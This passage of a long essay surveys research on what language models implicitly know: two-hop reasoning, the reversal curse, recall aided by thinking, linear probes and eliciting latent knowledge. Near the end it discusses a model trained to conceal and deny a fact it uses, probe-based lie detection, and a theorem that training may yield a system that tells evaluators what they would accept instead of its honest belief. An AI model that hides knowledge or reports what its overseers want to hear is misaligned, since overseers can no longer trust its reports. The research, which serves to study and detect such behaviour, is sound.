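The test also gives no cut-off for intermediate cases. Suppose a student can learn from a machine only that 8,633 has no factor below 50. She can then skip the first 15 primes and find the factor 89 after nine divisions instead of 24. The machine has done part of the work, but the test doesn't specify how much it must do to count as knowing the factor. The result also depends on what else a person may use. If someone without the phone book may call 545-3899 and ask who is speaking, having the book saves no work.

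A phone book passes the test without doing anything with the names in it. Bellare and Goldreich's definition requires more, because a prover must first convince the verifier. They say it is meant to capture only the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates, so it doesn't apply to a program that stores the number 7 but never responds to a challenge. Someone who looked in the program's memory could read the number immediately, so how hard it is to extract depends on whether one may look inside the machine or only run it.

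## Facts language models can derive but do not give when asked

Even without looking inside a language model, a researcher can ask it several questions that depend on the same facts. Sometimes the model states two facts correctly but fails on a question whose answer follows from them. If both facts are part of its information, it still knows the answer implicitly.

### Two-hop questions

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question and Lennon, whom the question doesn't mention, the *bridge*. A model can write down Lennon's name before it answers if it uses a chain of thought, but otherwise it must get from the song to Lennon and then to Ono within one forward pass.

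Even if a model correctly answers a question meant to test whether it can combine facts without a chain of thought, it may not have combined any. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model may have read her name and "United States" in the same text, or it may guess the United States because that is often the right answer. They therefore left out questions where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

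Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then fine-tuned four models on them (that is, trained the finished models further): Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, which requires combining both facts, answered with and without a chain of thought so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models were trained only on the single facts and then tested on the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

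All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the two-hop questions with a chain of thought, but no better than chance without one. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of the right city for two of the models, and it was no higher than that of a city taken at random from another question.

In terms of the five cases, the models reached these facts through intermediate steps. The training data helped by including worked examples of the kind of step to write. When Balesni and colleagues removed these examples, Llama's answers with a chain of thought became much worse. Even with the examples, the model had to supply the name "Hay" itself, so it did more than agree to steps that someone else had chosen.

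Whether Llama could also answer immediately depended on where it had met the two facts:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt, among ten unrelated pairs | Above chance |
| One invented, from fine-tuning, and one real | About 20% |

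When both facts are in the same training document, the model may just learn to associate Russ with Showing. The last row is better evidence that the model combines facts. The model learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and had to name the language's creator. No document could have linked the fictional person to the creator. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so if it could always combine the facts it recalled, it should have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions. It answered less than a third of that number, in each case immediately stating a fact it had never read.

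Balesni and colleagues found it surprising that one real fact made such a difference. They had already tested whether the failures came from the order in which facts were stored in the model's layers. A forward pass goes through the layers in a fixed order, so a model can't use the bridge to look up a fact stored in an earlier layer. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order. But forcing every pair into the right order didn't help.

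Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a better explanation. They trained a small model from scratch on facts about meaningless symbols, some of which they also combined into two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions, but only if the second fact had been the second step of a question in training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, however long they trained it. In their analysis, the lower layers found the bridge in either case. But when the model had seen the second fact only on its own, its upper layers had learned only to pass on an answer that the lower layers had already found. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers to use such facts when given the bridge in the form the lower layers produce. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose substantially, although this training contained none.

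This could also explain the results with Scala. Ordinary text may well have required Llama to identify Scala's creator from a description of Scala, but nothing in training had required it to identify Hay's birthplace from a description of her.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar pattern with ordinary sentences. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with details such as a birthday, an employer and a friend. For some of these people, the training text also included two-hop facts, such as the birthday of the person's friend. In the most successful version, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group, but only 1% about everyone else. It still got 82% of single facts right for the others, so missing facts can't explain the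 difference. Accuracy on two-hop questions about the others was 1–2% for all nine ways of writing the two-hop facts.

The 76% is hard to interpret because the model may have recalled some of the combined facts from its training data. Accuracy on three-hop questions was 1–2% in both groups, which supports this suspicion. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general method for combining facts.

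### Models that people actually use

Models trained from scratch on invented people are much smaller than any chatbot, and their training data contains very little text. With ready-made models, the problem is instead that a single correct answer may be luck. If the model then fails a two-hop question that depends on the same fact, it may simply never have learned that fact.

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by testing each fact several times. Their questions were about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. They counted a question only if the model gave every date consistently under different wordings and answered each part of the question correctly on its own. Three open models that were about equally reliable on single facts did very differently on questions that combined two facts. Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct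 on 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19. With so few questions, the difference between the two Qwen models could be chance, but the difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is too large for that. Allowing a chain of thought reduced failures by a factor of three to five, so in most of these cases the model could reach the answer through intermediate steps.

The difficulty of a question depended on more than the number of facts it combined. On questions that combined four dates, Qwen3-8B failed between 38.5% and 92.9% of the time, depending on whether it had to find the next event after a given one or put several events in order. This agrees with Soysal's objection that the number of steps in a proof is a poor measure of how hard the conclusion is to reach.

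The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on 20 two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The models got nearly all the single facts right but answered only 11 to 14 of the two-hop questions correctly. One model went from 12 to 14 when the researchers rephrased the questions. Twenty questions are too few to show much more than that a single phrasing is not a reliable test.

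These 2026 measurements all used small models. Balesni and colleagues also compared 19 models of different sizes, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions about real people and places. The models did worse without a chain of thought, though the gap may be shrinking as models grow. But larger models have memorised more, so this doesn't establish that they are better at combining facts. It is unclear how much the gap matters in practice, now that many models write a chain of thought by default.

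### Facts that no single document contains

In two-hop experiments, each fact appears in some training document. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) whether a model could also infer a fact that its training documents only hint at. They gave a city a code name and fine-tuned a model only on distances between this city and others. When asked which city it was, the model could answer "Paris" without a chain of thought, and it could use this to answer other questions about the city.

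Anyone who knows where a few cities are, and how far a place is from each, has enough information to locate it. The model immediately stated a fact it had derived during training. In another experiment, models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased. That goes beyond implicit knowledge, because even a long run of heads is compatible with a fair coin.

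A model could name Paris by luck, since Paris is a likely guess for any unknown city. Luck can't explain how models trained only on pairs of a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. However, Treutlein and colleagues found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated structures.

A model can piece together dozens of distances but can't combine two facts about Russ and Hay. One likely reason is that all the distances mention the same code name, so training can gradually change how the model treats that name. Because the question also contains the name, the model doesn't have to find an intermediate link between facts.

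Later work extended this to facts about the model itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices. The examples never described anyone as a risk-taker, but the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. We can count this as knowledge of their own tendencies only if we rule out that training merely made words about risk more likely in any answer.

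### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question, a failure they called the *reversal curse*. GPT-4 could name the mothers of celebrities such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but given a mother's name, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could name her child only 33% of the time. Models fine-tuned on invented facts failed in the same way, giving the right name no higher probability than a random one. This suggests that the failure is not only due to a shortage of texts that mention the mother first. The models had no such difficulty when the fact was in the prompt.

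*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a fact can produce a question that the original fact doesn't answer. If Ann is Russ's mother, then Russ is a child of Ann, but he may not be her only child. The reversal curse is a gap between implicit knowledge and the model's answers only when the reversed statement follows from the original.

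In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the preceding passage and seeing whether it could complete the fact. They then asked about the stored facts in both directions. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 could answer questions about 82.9% of them in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

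When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. The models therefore seem able to recognise many facts that they can't produce, just as someone stuck on the puzzle about MT can recognise the word "dreamt". But multiple choice is an easy test of recognition, because a model may pick the right name out of four by excluding the others or by choosing the best-known one. The test doesn't show that the model would reject the three wrong names if the right one were missing.

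Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse. This may be right for facts from Wikipedia, which other texts have probably stated in both orders, but it does not show that learning a fact in one direction is enough to know it in both. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that these work only if the model also has to predict the name that comes first in a sentence from the rest of it. The models then seem to store the two directions as separate entries, like a phone book and a reverse phone book, rather than understand that the relation works both ways.

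### Simple facts that take thinking

Thinking also helps with the reversal curse. When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 write a chain of thought, the difference between direct and reverse questions fell from 9 percentage points to 2. Thinking also helped with direct questions, which is more surprising because they seem to leave nothing to work out.

The leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model usually gave the right answer to all four versions of the question, two in each direction. By this standard, about a quarter to a third of the facts were not available without thinking, and 11–12% not even with it. In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they otherwise missed.

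Thinking helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, almost as high a share as from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Thinking raised recall by about 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

These results have at least three rival explanations. The models' answers became more consistent with thinking, which counts against the explanation that they gave more varied answers and so were right more often by luck. Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of question wording in 104 comparisons. Finally, the models may have inferred or guessed some answers instead of recalling them. Thinking recovered at most 20% of the facts that the models had not stored, which is evidence against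 this. However, the test for storage gives the model about a hundred words of context, which might sometimes be enough to work out the answer, so some facts that count as stored may be good guesses too.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps. They gave two sets of 1,000 factual questions to models whose thinking can be switched on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), asking each question up to 100 times. With thinking on, the models answered more of the questions correctly at least once, in some cases nearly twice as many.

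Under this measure, a model can give 100 different answers and succeed if one is right, but somebody who already knows the answer has to pick it out. That person may be supplying part of the knowledge, like the grandmaster who asks a beginner leading questions. Accuracy on a single attempt, which doesn't have this problem, also rose.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler contains no information about the question, but single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model evidently used the extra computation. On one set of questions, accuracy rose with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and it never reached the level achieved with real thinking.

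The content of the thoughts accounts for most of the rest of the improvement. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had written down while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the resulting short list to the model with thinking switched off. This restored most of the improvement. Recalling related facts seems to make the right one easier to find, much as someone might remember Beatrice Ogden's name by thinking about the other people in her building. But when the model wrote down false facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

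The model reaches these facts, too, through intermediate steps, but the steps are different from those in trial division. A student who divides 8,633 by one prime after another ends up with a proof, but a model that recalls three other bands from Manchester and then names Oasis does not. The model also had the answer all along, if Calderon and colleagues are right about what it had stored.

Language models that think before answering may not yet be very good at using that thinking to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling such models to "think step-by-step" consistently improved their recall, though only by a little over one percentage point for GPT-OSS-20B. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics.

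### Whether models accept what follows from their own statements

A model that names Tom Cruise's mother and then can't name her son has failed to draw a consequence of its own statement. A failure of recall could explain this, but it is harder to explain why a model would write down an inference and reject the same inference when someone else presents it.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that language models often reject an invalid step from their own proofs when shown that step alone and asked whether it is valid. They asked 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, to write proofs in a very simple formal language, and a program checked every step. On one of the easier tasks, GPT-4.1 wrote a correct proof 35% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% of the time. Their Epistemic Stability Index measures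 how well a model's proofs agree with its separate judgements, and they report that even top models can be highly unstable.

Such a model includes an invalid step in a proof, even though it identifies the step as invalid when asked about it. In one sense this is worse than the library visitor's failure to draw a conclusion, because the model asserts something it would deny a moment later. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what a model is committed to.

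Part of the instability could come from chance, since the same model might accept a step on one run and reject it on another, even in the same context. To show that context has an effect, researchers must compare how often a model's proofs disagree with its judgements and how often its repeated judgements disagree with each other. Difficulty writing in an unfamiliar notation could also contribute, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker overlooks minor errors of form.

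### What behaviour alone cannot show

A language model can give the same wrong answer for several reasons. It may not have stored the fact, may not find it when asked in that way, or may fail to combine it with another. It may also have learned to withhold the fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to write replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's sex. The model may be unable to state the fact it uses, or it may be hiding it.

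Asking more questions can narrow down which facts are unavailable to a model, but it can't prove that a fact is unavailable. If Calderon and colleagues had asked only direct questions, without letting the models think first, they would have concluded that the models lacked many facts that a longer answer or a multiple-choice question brought out. Some other question might bring out the facts that are still missing.

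When a model answers correctly about real facts, it is also usually unclear whether it combined two facts or remembered the result, because companies rarely publish their training data. Fine-tuning a model on invented facts avoids this problem, but the model may not store a few hundred fine-tuning sentences in the same way as facts that appeared in thousands of training documents.

A chain of thought also may not reveal how the model got to its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered better after writing only "Let me think" hundreds of times, so the text did not show how it found those answers.

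Finally, a model's wrong answer doesn't show how far it got before it failed. A typical mistake of the small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* was to give the bridge as the answer. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, they would say "Denmark". The model may have worked out the country and then failed to look up its capital, or it may have produced "Denmark" just because the word often appears near "Hamlet".

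## Facts read from a language model's internal activations

When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can study the model's *activations* as well as its answers. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from such a list, for example whether an answer in the prompt is correct.

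### How a probe works

The most common type is linear. It multiplies each activation h₁, …, h_d by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b)).

To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on prompts with known labels, such as questions followed by right or wrong answers, and saves the activations. A program then adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the language model unchanged. Researchers usually train one probe for each layer, use a separate set of examples to pick the best one, and test it on new examples.

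If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the label and that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use that information.

### Knowing as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold more facts than their outputs reveal. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Suppose a method S uses the model to give each candidate answer a score. One then forms every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, and the model's degree of knowledge relative to S is

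K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The model knows the fact perfectly if K = 1. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, though the experiments used only one wording.

Three of the scores are *external*, meaning they use only the model's output probabilities. They are the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to judge it. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score.

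One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
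| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers first, so K is 1. But it gives "Volvo" only an 8% probability of being correct. Someone who thought the right answer was 8% likely would not normally count as knowing it, so this definition requires less than recognition does.

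The study covered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another language model mark them. They added the reference answer by hand for the 64% of questions where the samples didn't include it.

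They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each question was paired with the model's right answer and a wrong one it had produced under more random sampling. If the wrong answers had come from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which would not help it rank answers to the same question.

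The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure is 7.2% if we count only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so most of these answers probably had a probability below 0.3%.

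Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison fits only partly, because someone else has to supply the word. A knowledge extractor outputs the secret, but this probe only ranks answers that a researcher has listed, and a complete list for questions about marriage would include billions of people. In terms of the five cases, an outside procedure recovers the fact, but only if the right answer is among its inputs.

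The reference answers also came from a database, while the wrong candidates came from the model's own samples. The probe may have picked up some difference between the two sources. To test this, one could take the right answers to other questions of the same type and add them to the list as wrong candidates.

The practical gain is small for the same reason. The models' most likely answers were correct 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the reference answer, this method would have reached 32%.

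### Reading a fact or computing it

A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve everything about the input. The activations for a question about 8,633 presumably contain its digits in some form, so a large probe could learn to do trial division. Its success would then not be evidence that the model had found a factor.

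Hewitt and Liang check for this with a *control task*, whose labels the model can't have learned. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

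| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate by a tenth of a percentage point, but it can memorise random labels almost as well as it identifies parts of speech. The linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech.

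*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that a probe's success with random labels is due to the probe alone. Each word is assigned one random label, so activations that make words easy to identify also make the labels easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, and they suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

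The probe can't work out a fact such as a book's author by itself, because the title doesn't determine the author and the 2,000 training questions in *Inside-Out* concerned other facts. Comparing the work needed with and without the model therefore supports crediting the model with the knowledge, as it did with the phone book. But the probe could still use clues in the text. For example, a rule that prefers answers repeating a word from the question would rank both Volvo answers first without any knowledge of buses.

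### Information that a limited reader can use

The question of whether a probe reads or computes assumes a sharp line between the two. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with a measure that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader, such as all linear probes. If a method f sees X and gives the true value of Y a probability f[X](Y), its error is −log₂ f[X](Y). Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average error that any method in V can achieve, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest without seeing X. The usable information from X to Y is

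I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory. Like implicit knowledge, mutual information doesn't account for computation, so an encrypted message has as much information about the sender's plans as the original text. For a reader who can't break the encryption, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message increases it, whereas no processing of a message can increase its mutual information with the plans.

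Suppose the activations at one layer of a language model contain two random bits, and Y is whether the bits differ. A linear probe can do no better, on this measure, than answer "50%" every time, so the usable information is 0. Now suppose a later layer also contains the product of the two bits. Their sum minus twice their product is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't, so a linear probe can extract the full 1 bit. Both probes are linear, so the difference must come from the model's computation between the layers.

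Comparing layers is therefore one way to find out whether the model or the reader of its activations computed the fact. Another is to subtract what the reader could get from the text alone. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only information usable beyond some other variable. That variable could be the words of the question and answer.

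The measure doesn't determine which set V to use. Using linear probes is a convention, much as the reasoner's 20-step budget was arbitrary, and a slightly larger probe may easily find a fact that no linear probe can.

### What the output already contains

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, applied several such controls. They gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the model said yes to all of them. A linear probe nevertheless scored 0.964, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranked above a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time. (Guessing would score 0.5.)

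The probe's score was at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 by the sixteenth, which suggests that the model itself did much of the computation. Some of the success came from the wording of the conclusions, since a probe scored 0.817 even when the model hadn't been given the premises. But when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

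The information had also reached the model's output. Before answering, the model calculates one number for "YES" and another for "NO", and ranking the conclusions by the difference between them scored 0.887. The model always said yes because the number for "YES" was always higher. Subtracting the same amount from every difference raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-weight model, the probe scored 0.989 and the output 0.980. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

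This doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared how answers were ordered. Subtracting a fixed number changes how many answers a model accepts but not their order. The probe also did better than P(True), which is much like the difference between "YES" and "NO". The tasks differ too, because the logic problems contain all the necessary information, while the model has to recall a record label from memory.

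Villuri and colleagues' tests of models that wrote conclusions themselves pose a more direct challenge. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with a score of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which could be recognized as mistakes without examining the models' activations. *Inside-Out* used short answers of the right type, which should reduce this problem, but measuring the reduction would require a comparison with a text-only classifier.

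The gap also varies with the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on three standard question sets, P(True) scored 0.93–0.95 and a measure based on activations scored 0.91–0.97. The activation measure did much better only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where it scored 0.93 and P(True) scored 0.48.

Gekhman and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion weights because larger ones would have cost too much, and Villuri and colleagues used none larger than 8 billion. In the logic task, the gap between probe and output was smaller in larger models, but it is unclear whether the same is true of recalled facts in models many times larger. Outsiders can't train probes on closed models, so they have to rely on behavioural tests, such as those of Calderon and colleagues.

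### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found parts of a model whose activations were related to truthfulness and shifted those activations in the direction associated with true statements. The model then correctly answered some questions it had previously got wrong.

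A single shift that works for many unrelated questions can't contain all their answers, so the researchers can't have put them all in themselves. That would be a serious concern if they had chosen a different change for each question. Villuri and colleagues likewise subtracted one fixed number, which can't contain 1,200 verdicts, so most of the information must have come from the model.

Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another, which is called *patching*. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will lead to a successful patch. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The study therefore compared each probe with a control trained on labels shuffled among activations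 at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Another control is to remove the fact from the model. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their activations to identify which candidate they recognised. For known facts, the method was right 70–87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Recognition stayed high when a model hid the answer. When further training made the model unlearn the fact, recognition fell to the level of questions it had never been able to answer. Unlearning would not have affected a method that relied on the wording of the questions, so the drop is good evidence that the signal depends on what the model has learned.

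A model's behaviour can also show that it uses a fact it denies knowing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers gave the model that denied knowing the user's sex two-option questions whose right answer depended on that fact. It did far better than a model that hadn't been trained on the secret. A probe that finds the user's sex in this model has therefore found information that the model also uses to choose its answers.

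### Probes trained without labels

Most probes need labelled examples, and people can label only statements they can check. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. The method records the model's activations for a question such as "Are cats mammals?", once with "yes" appended and once with "no". It then trains a probe to assign the two versions probabilities that add up to about 1, with one of them close to 1. A probe that tracks truth would meet this condition, because exactly one of the two answers is right.

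Many other features satisfy it too. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Varma, 2024) describes DeepMind experiments that added a character called Alice to the prompts. In one, the probe was meant to detect whether a film review was positive, and the prompt also mentioned Alice's opinion, which was unrelated to the review. The method picked up Alice's opinion much more strongly than the review's. In another, Alice was an anti-capitalist who answered correctly about every topic except companies. About half of the probes learned what Alice would say instead of what was true.

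Exactly one of "Alice would say yes" and "Alice would say no" is true, so consistency can't distinguish her opinion from the facts. A researcher who knows about Alice can remove her from the prompt, but ordinary text contains many opinions that no researcher put there, such as common beliefs. On TruthfulQA, where common beliefs are often wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.54–0.85 for contrast-consistent search and 0.80–0.94 for probes trained with labels.

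### Eliciting latent knowledge

Labels solve this problem only where someone knows the right answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. The environment is a set of variables that influence each other, and a variable is *latent* for the developers if they can't observe it directly. The system has its own model of these influences. Its answer is honest if it gives the most probable value according to that model and its observations, so an honest answer can be false.

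Suppose developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer evaluates its answers. An honest system reports its own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the engineer would accept. The main theorem assumes that

- the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question is about one of these, and the system makes no mistakes about what it observes
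- the training rewards answers that match the engineer's best guess
- the engineer is always right in training, but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it
- the training method is *indifferent* between systems that give the best possible answers in training, meaning that it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. If the engineer is right about all 1,000 pieces of code used in training, both systems get full marks, so nothing in the training distinguishes them. They differ only later, for example when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the honest system reports while the simulator calls the code correct.

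A companion theorem covers an engineer who makes predictable mistakes during training. If she always overlooks a type of bug that occurs in 20 of the 1,000 pieces, an honest system gets 980 marks and one that simulates her gets 1,000, so every system that is optimal by this standard is dishonest.

The main result shows only that no such method can *guarantee* honesty, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. The result doesn't give a probability that training will produce a simulator. It depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which actual training methods probably don't satisfy exactly, since they find some solutions more easily than others. If honest reporting is easier to learn than predicting the engineer, it may be the usual outcome, though the theorem neither supports this nor rules it out.

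The result also leaves open methods that use more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to provide feedback during training. A probe trained on the engineer's labels could still learn to detect what the engineer would call correct rather than what is correct. But probes can work in practice. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on deliberately "quirky" models, in which linear probes recovered correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong.

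Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that every system uses its own model of the world as well as possible. They explicitly set aside cases where one reasoner knows more only because it can compute more. Under their definition, the honest answer is therefore whatever the system's information makes most probable, whether or not the system could work it out in time. If a bug follows from what a system has read, but finding it would take more steps than the system can carry out, the honest answer is still to report the bug.

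## Do the formal accounts justify saying that a language model knows such facts?

Suppose a language model calls 8,633 prime when it has to answer with a single token, but finds the factor 89 when it can write out divisions first. Someone could use the formal accounts to argue that it knows the number is composite:

1. An agent knows a statement if its own procedure soundly computes that statement within the agent's resources.
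2. The language model's own procedure soundly computes, within the model's resources, that 8,633 is composite.
3. Therefore, the language model knows that 8,633 is composite.

The argument works only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, and two of them can easily change meaning. If "knows" means "has algorithmic knowledge from a sound algorithm", premise 1 is true by definition and the conclusion repeats premise 2. Language models pose no special difficulty for this definition, since even a wire can be an agent in this literature. If "knows" has its everyday meaning, premise 1 is a philosophical claim that no theorem about algorithmic knowledge can establish.

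The other term is "own procedure". If premise 2 is true because the model can write out divisions, the conclusion applies to a model that writes them out. It doesn't follow that the model knew the answer when it only said "prime".

### Which procedure is the model's own?

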